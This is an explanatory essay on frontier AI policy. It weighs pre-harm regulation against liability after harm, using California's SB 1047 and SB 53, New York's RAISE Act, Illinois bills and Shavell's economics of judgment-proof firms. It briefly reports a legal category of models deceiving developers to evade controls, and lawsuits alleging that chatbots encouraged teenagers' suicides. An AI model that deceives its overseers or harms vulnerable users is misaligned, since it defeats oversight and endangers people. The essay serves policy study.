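# Whether to act before an AI catastrophe or impose liability after it

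## What acting before harm and acting after harm mean

Governments can deal with a dangerous activity by setting duties that apply before anyone is harmed, which lawyers call ex ante regulation, or by leaving people free to act and making them pay for the damage they do, which lawyers call ex post liability. Most countries use both for cars. A driver needs a licence and working brakes, and she must still pay if she injures someone. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe are now working out how to combine the two for frontier models, the most capable general AI models. They worry that such a model could help someone build a weapon, or could carry out a destructive attack without human direction.

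Law on digital technology has mostly waited for harm. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) traces this to the 1990s, when legislators decided that an internet company should answer for illegal material only once it knew of an actual breach. The paper gives nuclear technology and human cloning as rare examples of fields that societies restricted in advance. The European Union's AI Act departed from the usual approach by borrowing from product safety law, though the accompanying proposals also included rules on compensation. So few people in this dispute want only rules before harm or only liability after it. They disagree about which duties should come first and how much liability can achieve alone.

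### One incident, five moments

An invented case shows the choices. A company trains a frontier model and releases it in March. In May its staff notice that the model is answering questions from several accounts about how to make a toxic gas. In July one user makes a small amount of the gas in his garage, and a neighbour spends a week in hospital. In October a different user releases a larger amount in a railway station, killing sixty people and seriously injuring twenty more.

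California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have imposed duties on developers before they trained a model. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety plan. A stricter law could have required a licence, as countries do for pilots, but none of the American bills discussed in this section does.

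Just before the March release, SB 1047 would have required the company to assess whether the model could cause or enable a catastrophe, to keep the test results, and to hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally contained a similar ban on release. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version dropped it. California's SB 53, which Newsom did sign in 2025, requires less at this stage. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

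In May the danger is close, but nobody has been harmed yet. At this point a state attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to stop or fix something. SB 1047 gave the attorney general that power. SB 53 contains no equivalent power against developers, judging by the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

The near miss happens in July. The neighbour can sue for her own injury, and a reporting law could bring the episode to the state's attention. SB 1047 set a 72-hour deadline for reporting any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe, including through a critical failure of controls. A safeguard that let those questions through might well qualify. SB 53 allows 15 days and defines four kinds of incident more narrowly. The first three are death or injury from unauthorised access to the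 model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury from loss of control of the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A user who poisons his neighbour with the model's help probably falls outside all four.

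By October, only the measures that apply after harm are left. The families can sue for damages, and the state can seek penalties for any duty the company broke in the lead-up to the harm.

| Instrument | When it applies | What it demands of the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before training or release | Permission, or proof of conformity, before going ahead | Closest case: the EU's conformity assessment for high-risk systems |
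| Mandatory testing | Before release | Checks for the ability to cause a catastrophe | SB 1047 |
| Published safety plan | Before release and afterwards | A public account of how it finds and reduces catastrophic risk | SB 53 |
| Audit | Usually once a year | Access for an outsider who checks compliance | SB 1047; Illinois SB 315 |
| Court order | When danger appears or the developer breaks a duty | To stop, or to repair the fault | SB 1047 |
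| Penalty for breach without harm | After a breach | Payment to the state | SB 53 |
| Damages | After an injury | Payment to the victims | Ordinary injury law |

Spring would have been the best time for an audit to catch a problem. Suppose the company's safety plan promised a filter for questions about chemical weapons, but nobody ever switched it on. An auditor with access to the company's records could discover this, which the public could not learn from the plan alone. SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in May 2026, requires such an audit every year, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

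### What a victim has to prove

The families of the dead would probably begin with negligence, the ordinary basis for a claim over an accidental injury. They would have to show that the company owed the victims a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the deaths, and that they suffered a loss. Much of the trial would be about what a careful developer does, including whether the company tested its model for help with chemical weapons and whether rival models refused the same questions. SB 1047 would have made the safety plan that the developer wrote before the harm part of the evidence. It would have pointed courts to the plan's quality, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

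Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. A firm that blasts rock with dynamite generally pays for the damage next door however careful it was. If a court or legislature treated frontier models the same way, the families would not have to argue about whether the filters and tests were adequate, but they would still have to prove causation.

Causation is awkward here because someone other than the company carries out the fatal attack. A court asks whether the attack would have happened without the model, and then whether the link is close enough to hold the company responsible for another person's crime. Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, addressed the second question in a July 2024 letter about SB 1047. The company wrote that courts would rightly not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned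 on its machine, since the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. Developers can in principle train a model to refuse, so in Anthropic's view they have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

Legislators can make the link easier or harder to establish through their choice of wording. SB 1047 covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", and SB 53 refers to a risk that the developer's activity will "materially contribute" to deaths. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the original RAISE Act was narrower, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Both California bills also exclude harm from information that people could readily find elsewhere, so the October attack might not count under either if the attacker's instructions were available in a public library.

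If the families win, they receive compensatory damages, which cover losses such as lost income, funeral costs and the pain of the injured. The neighbour's claim from July would come to little more than her hospital bill, her lost wages and an amount for her suffering. A court can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others, but California law requires clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek punitive damages under the same section of the state's Civil Code.

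All of that describes a private lawsuit, in which the victims sue and keep the money. With a public penalty, the state sues and keeps the money, and the amount depends on the breach and any cap the legislature set. Under SB 53 the cap is $1 million per violation, whether sixty people have died or none, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the RAISE Act likewise gives victims no right to sue under the act itself. The October families can still sue in California because SB 53 preserves their rights under existing law, including negligence.

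### Penalties before harm

The bills here contain pre-harm enforcement, which means the state can penalise a company, or take it to court, for breaking a duty that already applied, even if no harm has occurred. Similarly, a city can fine a restaurant for a broken refrigerator before any customer falls ill. The phrase "pre-harm liability", which comes up in this debate, misleads people because it suggests that a company would have to pay in advance for an attack that might never happen, which none of these bills requires.

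In its July letter, Anthropic made "pre-harm enforcement" one of its main objections to SB 1047 as it then stood, because the state could seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". The company argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. Under its counter-proposal, the state could still act before harm against a developer that failed to write, publish or implement a safety plan, lied about the plan, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. The state could no longer judge the plan's contents in advance.

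The legislature moved partly toward acting after harm. Under the final SB 1047, a developer that broke its safety duties faced a civil penalty only if the breach caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing. Without such harm or threat, the attorney general could still seek an injunction. Anthropic (2024), in a second letter that August, called this power "substantially narrower" than the earlier ones but still open to overreach.

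SB 53 is the milder law on most points, but it reaches further here because a large developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish or follow its plan, even without any injury or imminent danger. The company with the unused filter could owe a penalty from the day its practice departed from its plan.

The July poisoning is different because the neighbour was hurt, so ordinary liability already covers her. People dispute whether a court should also make the company pay for the much larger disaster that her injury showed was possible.

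### How many people make a catastrophe

Each of these laws and bills needs a threshold above which harm counts as catastrophic. The October attack, which killed or seriously injured eighty people and caused property damage far below the dollar thresholds, counts as catastrophic under some of them but not others.

| Law or bill | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Does the October attack reach it? |
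|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million, for some kinds of harm | Depends on the court |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
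| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No |

Summaries of these numbers are often slightly off. SB 53's threshold is death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", meaning at least 51, but the Future of Privacy Forum gives it as "50 or more". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of a draft from July 2025, first describes the threshold as more than 100 deaths, but the definition it then gives counts deaths and serious injuries together.

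That draft also added up the victims of "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law counts only the victims of a single incident. Ten separate poisonings with eight victims each would therefore not meet SB 53's threshold, although together they would harm as many people as the station attack. The required number of victims fell by half between the draft and the law, but the counting rule became stricter, so the threshold may not have become easier to meet. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

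SB 1047's $500 million damage threshold applied only to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the bill required "mass casualties" but did not define the term, so a court would have had to decide whether eighty victims in a railway station were enough. The bill also covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

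New York rewrote its law to match California's, lowering the threshold from "one hundred or more people" in the New York State Senate text of the original act to "more than fifty" in the Senate text of the amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Illinois General Assembly used California's figures in SB 315.

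SB 53 uses its threshold to define the risks that a developer has to plan for. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, uses its threshold to define the harms for which a developer with a published safety plan would escape liability unless it acted intentionally or recklessly. A lower threshold therefore means more duties for developers under SB 53 but more protection for them under SB 3444. The October case has twenty fewer victims than the threshold, so SB 3444 would not affect the families' negligence claim. With twenty more victims, the families would have to prove recklessness or intent if the company had met the bill's conditions.

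### The four positions

People who favor acting before a catastrophe want the state to require safety measures such as testing and audits, and to enforce those requirements before anyone is harmed.

Some people prefer open standards with liability after harm, as Anthropic did in 2024. They would let developers write and publish their own safety plans, and would make developers share the cost if a poor plan contributes to a disaster.

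Supporters of liability for near misses want courts to add punitive damages in cases like the neighbour's, so that a developer pays for risking a catastrophe even if, by luck, it didn't happen.

Those who would limit liability in return for safety duties would protect a developer from most claims over a catastrophe if it has published a safety plan and followed it. They include OpenAI, which backs SB 3444, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*.

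## How the prospect of liability changes a developer's choices

All four positions depend on how companies respond to the threat of a lawsuit. Since the 1970s, economists have studied that response with a model of a company that can spend money to make an accident less likely. The model explains why liability can work well for ordinary accidents but may do little to prevent a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

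### What the firm pays and what society loses

A firm spends an amount x on safety. For a frontier developer, this might include testing, filters, security for the model weights and staff who watch for misuse. The probability of a disaster, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. A disaster would cause harm H.

Society bears the cost of the care as well as the harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

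x + p(x)·H

At that level, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. In symbols, −p′(x)·H = 1, where p′(x) is the rate at which the probability changes as spending rises. Beyond that level, each additional dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected harm, so the optimal level of care in the model always leaves some risk.

The firm doesn't suffer the harm itself, so it minimises a different sum, x + p(x)·L, where L is what it expects to pay if the disaster happens. If L equals H, the two sums are identical and the firm chooses the best level of care out of self-interest. Much of liability's appeal is that nobody in government has to know which precautions are worth taking. If L is smaller than H, the firm takes too little care.

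An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm and the developer is worth $100 billion. Its new model has a 1 percent chance of causing the disaster, and spending $4 billion on precautions would cut this to 0.2 percent. Expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion, an $8 billion gain for society, so the precautions are well worth the cost.

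But the developer can't lose more than the $100 billion it has, so its expected damages are $1 billion without the care and $0.2 billion with it. It won't spend $4 billion on care to save $0.8 billion. The developer would have to be worth at least $500 billion for the care to be worth its cost.

Liability can still affect this developer's choices. Suppose the cheapest measures account for $200 million of the $4 billion and would alone cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.7 percent. The firm would buy them because they would save it $300 million in expected damages. But it would not spend the other $3.8 billion, even though that money would have prevented another $5 billion of expected harm.

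### When the harm is larger than the firm

Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out how this affects the care people take to avoid accidents. In one example, a person with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident exactly as he would treat one that did $30,000 of harm, because he loses $30,000 either way. Shavell's other example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

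In Shavell's model, a firm that must pay for any harm it causes takes no care if its assets are low enough. Above that level, care rises with the firm's assets. Once the possible harm exceeds those assets, a larger harm does not lead the firm to take more care. A developer with less than $100 billion in assets would therefore spend the same amount to prevent a $100 billion disaster as to prevent an equally likely $1 trillion disaster. A legal cap on damages would weaken the incentive in the same way.

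A large developer can easily afford the damages for some harms that the law counts as catastrophic. The October attack in the previous section killed sixty people and seriously injured twenty. Even at $20 million for each victim, damages would come to $1.6 billion, which a company worth $100 billion could pay. The same judgment might bankrupt a small developer. The judgment-proof problem therefore begins at a different level of damages for each company, and the catastrophe thresholds in the state laws are a poor guide to that level.

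A disaster would also drive away a developer's customers and investors, perhaps for good. These losses do encourage care, but they come out of the same $100 billion as the damages, so they don't increase the most that the owners can lose. Executives, however, can also lose their freedom. Shavell suggests criminal penalties as one remedy for this reason, though he notes that they are costly for society to impose.

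### When victims can't prove the cause

A firm may also expect to pay too little because it might never lose a lawsuit. In the formal model in Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the firm minimises

x + p(x)·q·min{h, y}

Here h is the harm, y is the firm's assets, min{h, y} is the smaller of the two, and q is the probability that victims sue after the harm occurs. Shavell's q accounts for cases in which nobody sues because the harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly over many people. One can extend it to cases in which victims sue but fail to prove causation.

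The table applies this to the hypothetical developer, which will spend the $4 billion on care only if doing so saves it at least that much.

| What the firm expects to pay after a disaster | Expected saving from the care | Does it buy the care? |
|---|---|---|
| The full $1 trillion, with certainty | $8 billion | Yes |
| The full $1 trillion, with a 40 percent chance that victims win | $3.2 billion | No |
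| Its $100 billion, with certainty | $0.8 billion | No |
| Its $100 billion, with a 40 percent chance that victims win | $0.32 billion | No |

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that economists long used "disappearing defendant" (one who escapes liability) and "judgment proof injurer" (one who can't pay in full) as synonyms, and propose to separate them. The distinction matters because a court can make up for lawsuits that fail by awarding more in those that succeed. If victims win 40 percent of the time, damages of two and a half times the harm restore the right incentive for a firm that can pay them. But a firm with $100 billion can't pay even $1 trillion in damages, so a larger award makes no difference to it. Those who favor punitive damages for near misses hope to avoid this problem by making the firm pay while it is still solvent.

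### Negligence and strict liability

The example so far assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was careful. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would treat the $4 billion of care as reasonable, the developer can spend the money and be free of liability, or save it and face a 1 percent chance of losing everything.

With $100 billion at stake, the firm still chooses to save the money, since 1 percent of its wealth is only $1 billion. A firm worth $450 billion would take the care, because skipping it carries an expected cost of $4.5 billion. Under strict liability, the same firm would skip the care, because taking it would reduce expected damages by only $3.6 billion. The break-even point is $400 billion under negligence and $500 billion under strict liability. Shavell proves in his 1986 paper that, in general, firms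 begin to take the right level of care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability, because care removes their liability rather than just making it less likely.

This advantage depends on how one treats the cost of care. Shavell assumed for simplicity that care takes effort but doesn't use up the money available to pay victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence. A possible reason is that when a disaster bankrupts a firm, any money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims. At a 1 percent risk of disaster, though, this makes care only about one cent in the dollar cheaper, so it would hardly affect the invented developer.

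Another weakness of negligence is that a careful firm has no reason to ask whether it should do something so dangerous at all. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that careful injurers will do too much of a risky activity because they don't pay for the accidents that remain. After the company spends $4 billion on care, the invented model still carries $2 billion of expected harm, all of which the public bears under negligence. If the model would add only $1 billion of value beyond the company's costs, the company would release it, and society would be worse off. Under strict liability, a company with enough money to cover the damages would keep it off the market.

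For this reason Shavell prefers strict liability for dangerous activities. American courts generally impose it only if an activity is uncommon as well as dangerous. Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) argues that requiring an activity to be uncommon makes no sense, since it exempts common activities however dangerous they are. Under the existing test, a court could decide either way on whether strict liability applies to frontier AI, because few companies train frontier models but many people use them.

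### Insurance and other ways to raise the stakes

If a developer has too little wealth for liability to make it careful, a legislature could require it to buy insurance. The developer won't buy enough voluntarily, because full cover for the hypothetical disaster would cost $10 billion at a fair price, while its expected loss without cover is only $1 billion. Nine-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that the developer would otherwise leave to its victims.

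In theory, compulsory insurance can solve this completely. An insurer that can see how careful the firm is would charge $10 billion without the care and $2 billion with it. The firm would then spend $4 billion on care to save $8 billion in premiums, which is what society wants. But if the insurer can't see the care, it charges the same premium either way, and a fully insured firm has no reason to spend anything on care. Compulsory cover would then leave the public less safe than no cover, because an uninsured firm at least risks losing its own $100 billion. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also concludes that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can observe care.

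His earlier paper gives the example of a nuclear plant. An insurer can easily check whether the plant has installed a safety device, but may struggle to tell how well it trains its operators. Frontier AI also involves both kinds of care. An insurer could confirm that a filter for questions about chemical weapons is switched on, but would find it much harder to judge whether the model's testers tried hard to find its dangers, or whether managers listened to them.

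Compulsory insurance works only if someone can pay the claim. An insurer with $50 billion in assets that sells $1 trillion of cover is judgment-proof too, because it has no financial reason to guard against losses beyond the $50 billion it could lose. If nobody could pay for a disaster, the risk is uninsurable, and compulsory insurance only moves the problem from the developer to the insurer.

Shavell considers several other remedies. A legislature could let only firms with a minimum level of assets engage in the activity. This would exclude some firms that should be allowed, such as a chemical plant that could cover its expected losses of $100,000 but not a rare accident that costs several million. A court could hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which helps if the parent has money and some control over the subsidiary. The state could also regulate safety directly, which works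 even when a firm's wealth is limited. But a firm that obeys the rules still doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may continue an activity that isn't worth the danger.

### Four conditions for choosing between them

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), Shavell names four things that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that existing law mostly follows this logic. Ordinary accidents have the features that favor liability, while serious hazards to health and the environment have those that favor regulation.

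If firms understand their own risks better than officials do, liability has an advantage because it lets firms decide what precautions to take. A developer knows how it trained its model, what the tests found and how customers use it. Anthropic made a version of this argument in 2024, when it argued that officials might enforce the wrong safety practices. But a government may know more about other parts of the problem, such as which terrorist groups are trying to obtain a nerve agent. Shavell's formal model allows for this split. If a firm underestimates a danger that only the regulator can see, it will take even less care under liability than its limited assets would suggest. For frontier AI, neither side may know the risks, in which case the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether tests can reveal the danger in advance.

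A possible harm larger than the developer could pay for is a reason to prefer regulation, while a smaller one is a reason to prefer liability. A single model may cause both kinds of harm. The threat of a lawsuit could make its developer careful about bad medical advice while doing little to make it careful about a pandemic.

**The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Shavell was thinking of pollution, where a cancer might appear decades after the exposure and nobody can tell which factory caused it. An AI-assisted attack would be easier to trace in some ways, since the police would investigate at once and the developer might have records of the conversations. It would be harder to trace if the attacker used several models, or downloaded one and ran it on his own computer, where the developer would have no records. Even with perfect records, a court would have to decide how much the model's answers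 added to what the attacker could have found elsewhere.

Regulation costs money to administer every year, whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts are needed only when somebody is hurt. This is a strong reason not to inspect everyone who cuts down a garden tree, but a weak reason not to inspect frontier AI developers, because there are few of them. The cost of an inspection also looks small beside the $4 billion of care in the example, though a badly designed rule could delay useful models and cost far more than the inspectors' salaries.

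Two of the conditions, ability to pay and administrative cost, therefore favor rules imposed before harm occurs for the largest disasters. The chance of escaping a lawsuit probably does too, but less clearly. Supporters of liability have their best argument on knowledge, which is also the condition people disagree about most.

### Why the two can work together

Shavell's formal model also covers firms that face both regulation and liability. The regulator knows the average danger but not which firms are more dangerous, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Under regulation alone, that standard suits the average firm but requires too much care from safer firms and too little from more dangerous ones. Adding liability gives the more dangerous firms a reason to exceed the standard. The regulator can then lower it slightly, which spares the safer firms some needless expense.

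Shavell finds that when firms' assets are low enough, or their chance of being sued is small enough, the threat of liability leads none of them to do more than regulation requires. Regulation alone is then as good as regulation combined with liability. This result counts against relying on liability to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster. But it isn't a reason to abolish liability for AI developers, because each firm in the model can cause only one size of harm, while a real developer can also cause many smaller harms that it could pay for.

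Another argument for combining the two applies even to a company that can pay every claim. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, studied a firm that doesn't know what a court will later call reasonable care. Kolstad and colleagues published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in 1990. Their firm minimises

C(x) + A(x)·R(x)

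where C(x) is the cost of a level of care x, A(x) is the expected harm, and R(x) is the probability that the court will decide the care was inadequate. Extra care helps this firm in two ways. It makes an accident less likely or less severe, and it improves the firm's chance of winning in court.

A firm that is nearly sure how much care a court will require can escape almost all liability by taking a little more, so it tends to take slightly more care than it should. If the firm has very little idea what the court will require, spending another million dollars on care barely changes its chance of winning, and it might win even if it was careless, so it tends to take too little. Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering as their example of a new technology with an uncertain standard of care. The standard for frontier AI is similarly uncertain, since courts have had little chance to decide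 what a careful developer does.

A minimum safety rule helps when the firm would otherwise take too little care. The firm knows that no court will accept less than the legal minimum, so it expects a stricter court and takes more care. If the firm was already taking too much care, the rule makes the problem worse. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that the minimum should usually be lower than the ideal level of care, because liability will lead the firm to make up the difference. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a gap in this argument and filled it with what they call a mild additional premise.

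A modest rule of this kind resembles SB 53's requirement that developers publish a safety plan and follow it. But in the model the regulator chooses the minimum level of care, whereas SB 53 lets each developer choose its own. A developer that promises little has a low minimum, and its plan may give a court little basis for judging its conduct.

Kolstad and colleagues also assume that the firm can pay. If a $100 billion company causes a trillion-dollar disaster, it can pay only about a tenth of the damage, so the threat of liability won't push it very far beyond the legal minimum. If that minimum is set well below the ideal, most of the shortfall will remain. Legislators who worry mainly about such disasters would need a stricter rule than the paper recommends.

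Deaths raise a separate problem because no court can fully compensate a person who has died. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that when victims receive only part of their loss, negligence liability alone can produce the wrong result, and combining it with safety rules may be best. The paper deals with victims who can affect their own exposure to the danger, as a pedestrian can by staying off a busy road. Its argument applies only loosely to catastrophic misuse, such as a gas attack in a railway station, which people there have little chance to avoid.

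### What a race adds

The standard economic model of liability has one firm, but frontier developers compete to release better AI models sooner. A developer that tests for an extra month must pay the testers' wages and may also lose many customers to a rival.

Suppose the company in the invented example is now rich enough to pay the full $1 trillion. The care costs $4 billion and saves the company $8 billion in expected damages. But the care also delays the release, which would send $5 billion of profit to a rival. The total cost to the company is then $9 billion, which is more than the care saves, so the company skips it. If the rival's model is just as useful and just as safe, society loses nothing when the profit moves. Society should therefore still want the care for $4 billion, but the company won't take it even though liability is working perfectly.

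Liability doesn't make a company pay for putting pressure on its rivals either. If one developer releases early and a second cuts its testing short to keep up, the second pays for any disaster its own model causes. The first made that disaster more likely but will probably owe nothing, because courts don't treat starting the rush as causing the harm.

A testing rule that applies to every developer removes much of this pressure, since it delays them all by the same month. It helps less if some rivals are in countries without the rule. Competition can also reward careful developers, as when a bank chooses the model least likely to leak its data. But this works best when the customer would suffer the harm. The bank has much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help somebody attack a railway station.

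### Evidence from other industries

Economists have tested parts of this theory on oil wells, factories and petrol stations. None of their studies involves a disaster on the scale of the invented example, but they show whether firms behave as the model predicts when a change in the law raises or lowers the amount they stand to lose.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied oil and gas producers in Texas. An owner who abandons a well without plugging it may pollute the groundwater, and small producers could avoid paying for the damage by going bankrupt. In the early 2000s, Texas began to require nearly all producers to post a bond, a financial guarantee that the state can claim if the producer doesn't clean up. Comparing the industry before and after the change, Boomhower found that about one producer in twenty left the market, mostly small firms with worse environmental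 records. Many of the small firms that stayed produced a little less oil, while the largest producers changed little. Pollution problems fell sharply.

This is good evidence that judgment-proof firms take too many risks and that they change their behavior when the law puts more of their money at stake. It applies best to small AI developers that could cause millions or billions of dollars in harm. The Texas bonds were small enough for a bank or insurer to guarantee, but nobody could guarantee a bond of $1 trillion.

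Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a 1998 United States Supreme Court ruling that made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. The ruling changed less in parts of the country where lower courts already protected parents, so Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries there with subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. They found that the second group increased its toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent. These subsidiaries seem to have spent less on pollution control, since their production didn't rise to match.

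That supports Shavell's suggestion that parent companies should be liable, and it would matter if a large technology company put its riskiest AI work into a subsidiary with few assets. The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI catastrophes. Toxic emissions happen every day and a firm can measure them, so a manager who cuts spending on pollution control can see the result within a year. Cutting spending on catastrophe prevention will usually have no visible result, because the catastrophe may never happen.

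The best evidence on insurance comes from underground fuel tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) followed individual fuel stations over fourteen years. Michigan had a public fund that paid to clean up leaks and didn't charge owners according to their risk. When the state closed the fund, owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks that were likely to leak. Leaks fell by more than 20 percent, or over 3,000 in eight years, largely because owners closed or replaced their worst tanks.

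Insurers can check a tank's age and material, and they have records of thousands of earlier leaks. So the study fits Shavell's prediction that insurance improves safety when insurers can observe care. Insurers of frontier models might improve safety in the same way for frequent, modest losses such as data leaks. They have no comparable records for engineered pandemics, and could get them only after the kind of disaster the insurance was meant to help prevent.

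A large firm can try to avoid liability by leaving hazardous work to a small one, which would have little money for victims to claim. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, compared industries that exposed workers to dangerous substances with safer ones between 1967 and 1980, when companies increasingly expected lawsuits over diseases that take years to appear. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations by about 20 percent.

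The study can't show what each company intended, and other changes in those industries may explain some of the growth. But of the four studies, it most closely addresses the problem of harm larger than a firm's assets, and it suggests that heavier liability can produce more judgment-proof firms. A tiny company can't afford to train a frontier model alone, but a developer could more easily leave the riskier uses of a finished model to small companies. A law that makes only the final seller liable would therefore encourage the same response.

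### What chatbot companies changed after deaths

The closest evidence from AI itself comes from lawsuits over the deaths of individual users. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company that runs the service, along with its founders and Google, which had close business ties with the company.

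In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including negligence and product liability. She said she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

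Character.AI announced new safety measures around the time Garcia sued, including a message that directs users to a suicide prevention line. Later it built a separate version for teenagers. In October 2025 it said it would stop users under eighteen from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By then it faced more lawsuits, a federal inquiry into companion chatbots and a new California law on them, so one can't credit the ban to Garcia's case alone.

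The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They said ChatGPT had encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. On the day they filed *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls about a month later. In its formal answer in November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that Raine had misused it.

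Both companies changed their products quickly, well before any court had ordered them to pay, as the model predicts for a harm of this size. The families could identify the company, the conversations survived as evidence, and either company could afford the damages. More deaths would have meant more lawsuits and more bad publicity, so each company had a strong reason to prevent them.

Liability gives a developer a weaker incentive to spend money on preventing a trillion-dollar disaster, because the first lawsuit would bankrupt it. The changes made after these deaths also didn't address catastrophic risks. Parental controls, for example, can protect a teenager in distress but won't stop an adult who wants to make a poisonous gas.

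## The case for acting before a catastrophe

Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products after users died, and the changes may protect the users who came later. People who want rules before a catastrophe accept that companies and governments can learn from many harms in this way. They doubt that it will work for the worst ones. Their argument runs:

1. Nobody could reverse some of the harms that frontier AI might cause, or compensate the victims.
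2. A government needs time to write a law, pass it and make companies comply.
3. AI capabilities may advance faster than that.
4. So a government that waits for the first severe harm may get no chance to correct its mistake.

How strict an early rule should be also depends on how likely the harm is and what the rule would cost.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that lawmakers move slowly compared with AI. Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks that in that time AI could go from a toy to something as capable as a country of geniuses.

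### The timing test

The premises about speed come down to one comparison. Let G be the gap between the first severe harm and a harm that nobody can reverse. Waiting fails if

G < D + L + C

where D is the time it takes to detect the first harm and trace it to AI, L is the time it takes to legislate, and C is the time companies then need to comply.

In the invented case of the railway station attack, the poisoning happens in July and the deaths follow in October. If the state has no AI law, then even legislators who hear about the poisoning on the day it happens have only three months to pass one and get the company to obey it, and real laws have usually taken much longer.

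| Law | From | To | Months | Doublings, at one every four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Power to fine developers of general-purpose models, August 2026 | About 63 | Almost 16 |
| California's frontier AI law | Introduction of SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | About 23 | Almost 6 |
| US drug safety law | Deaths from a toxic medicine, autumn 1937 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | About 9 | About 2 |

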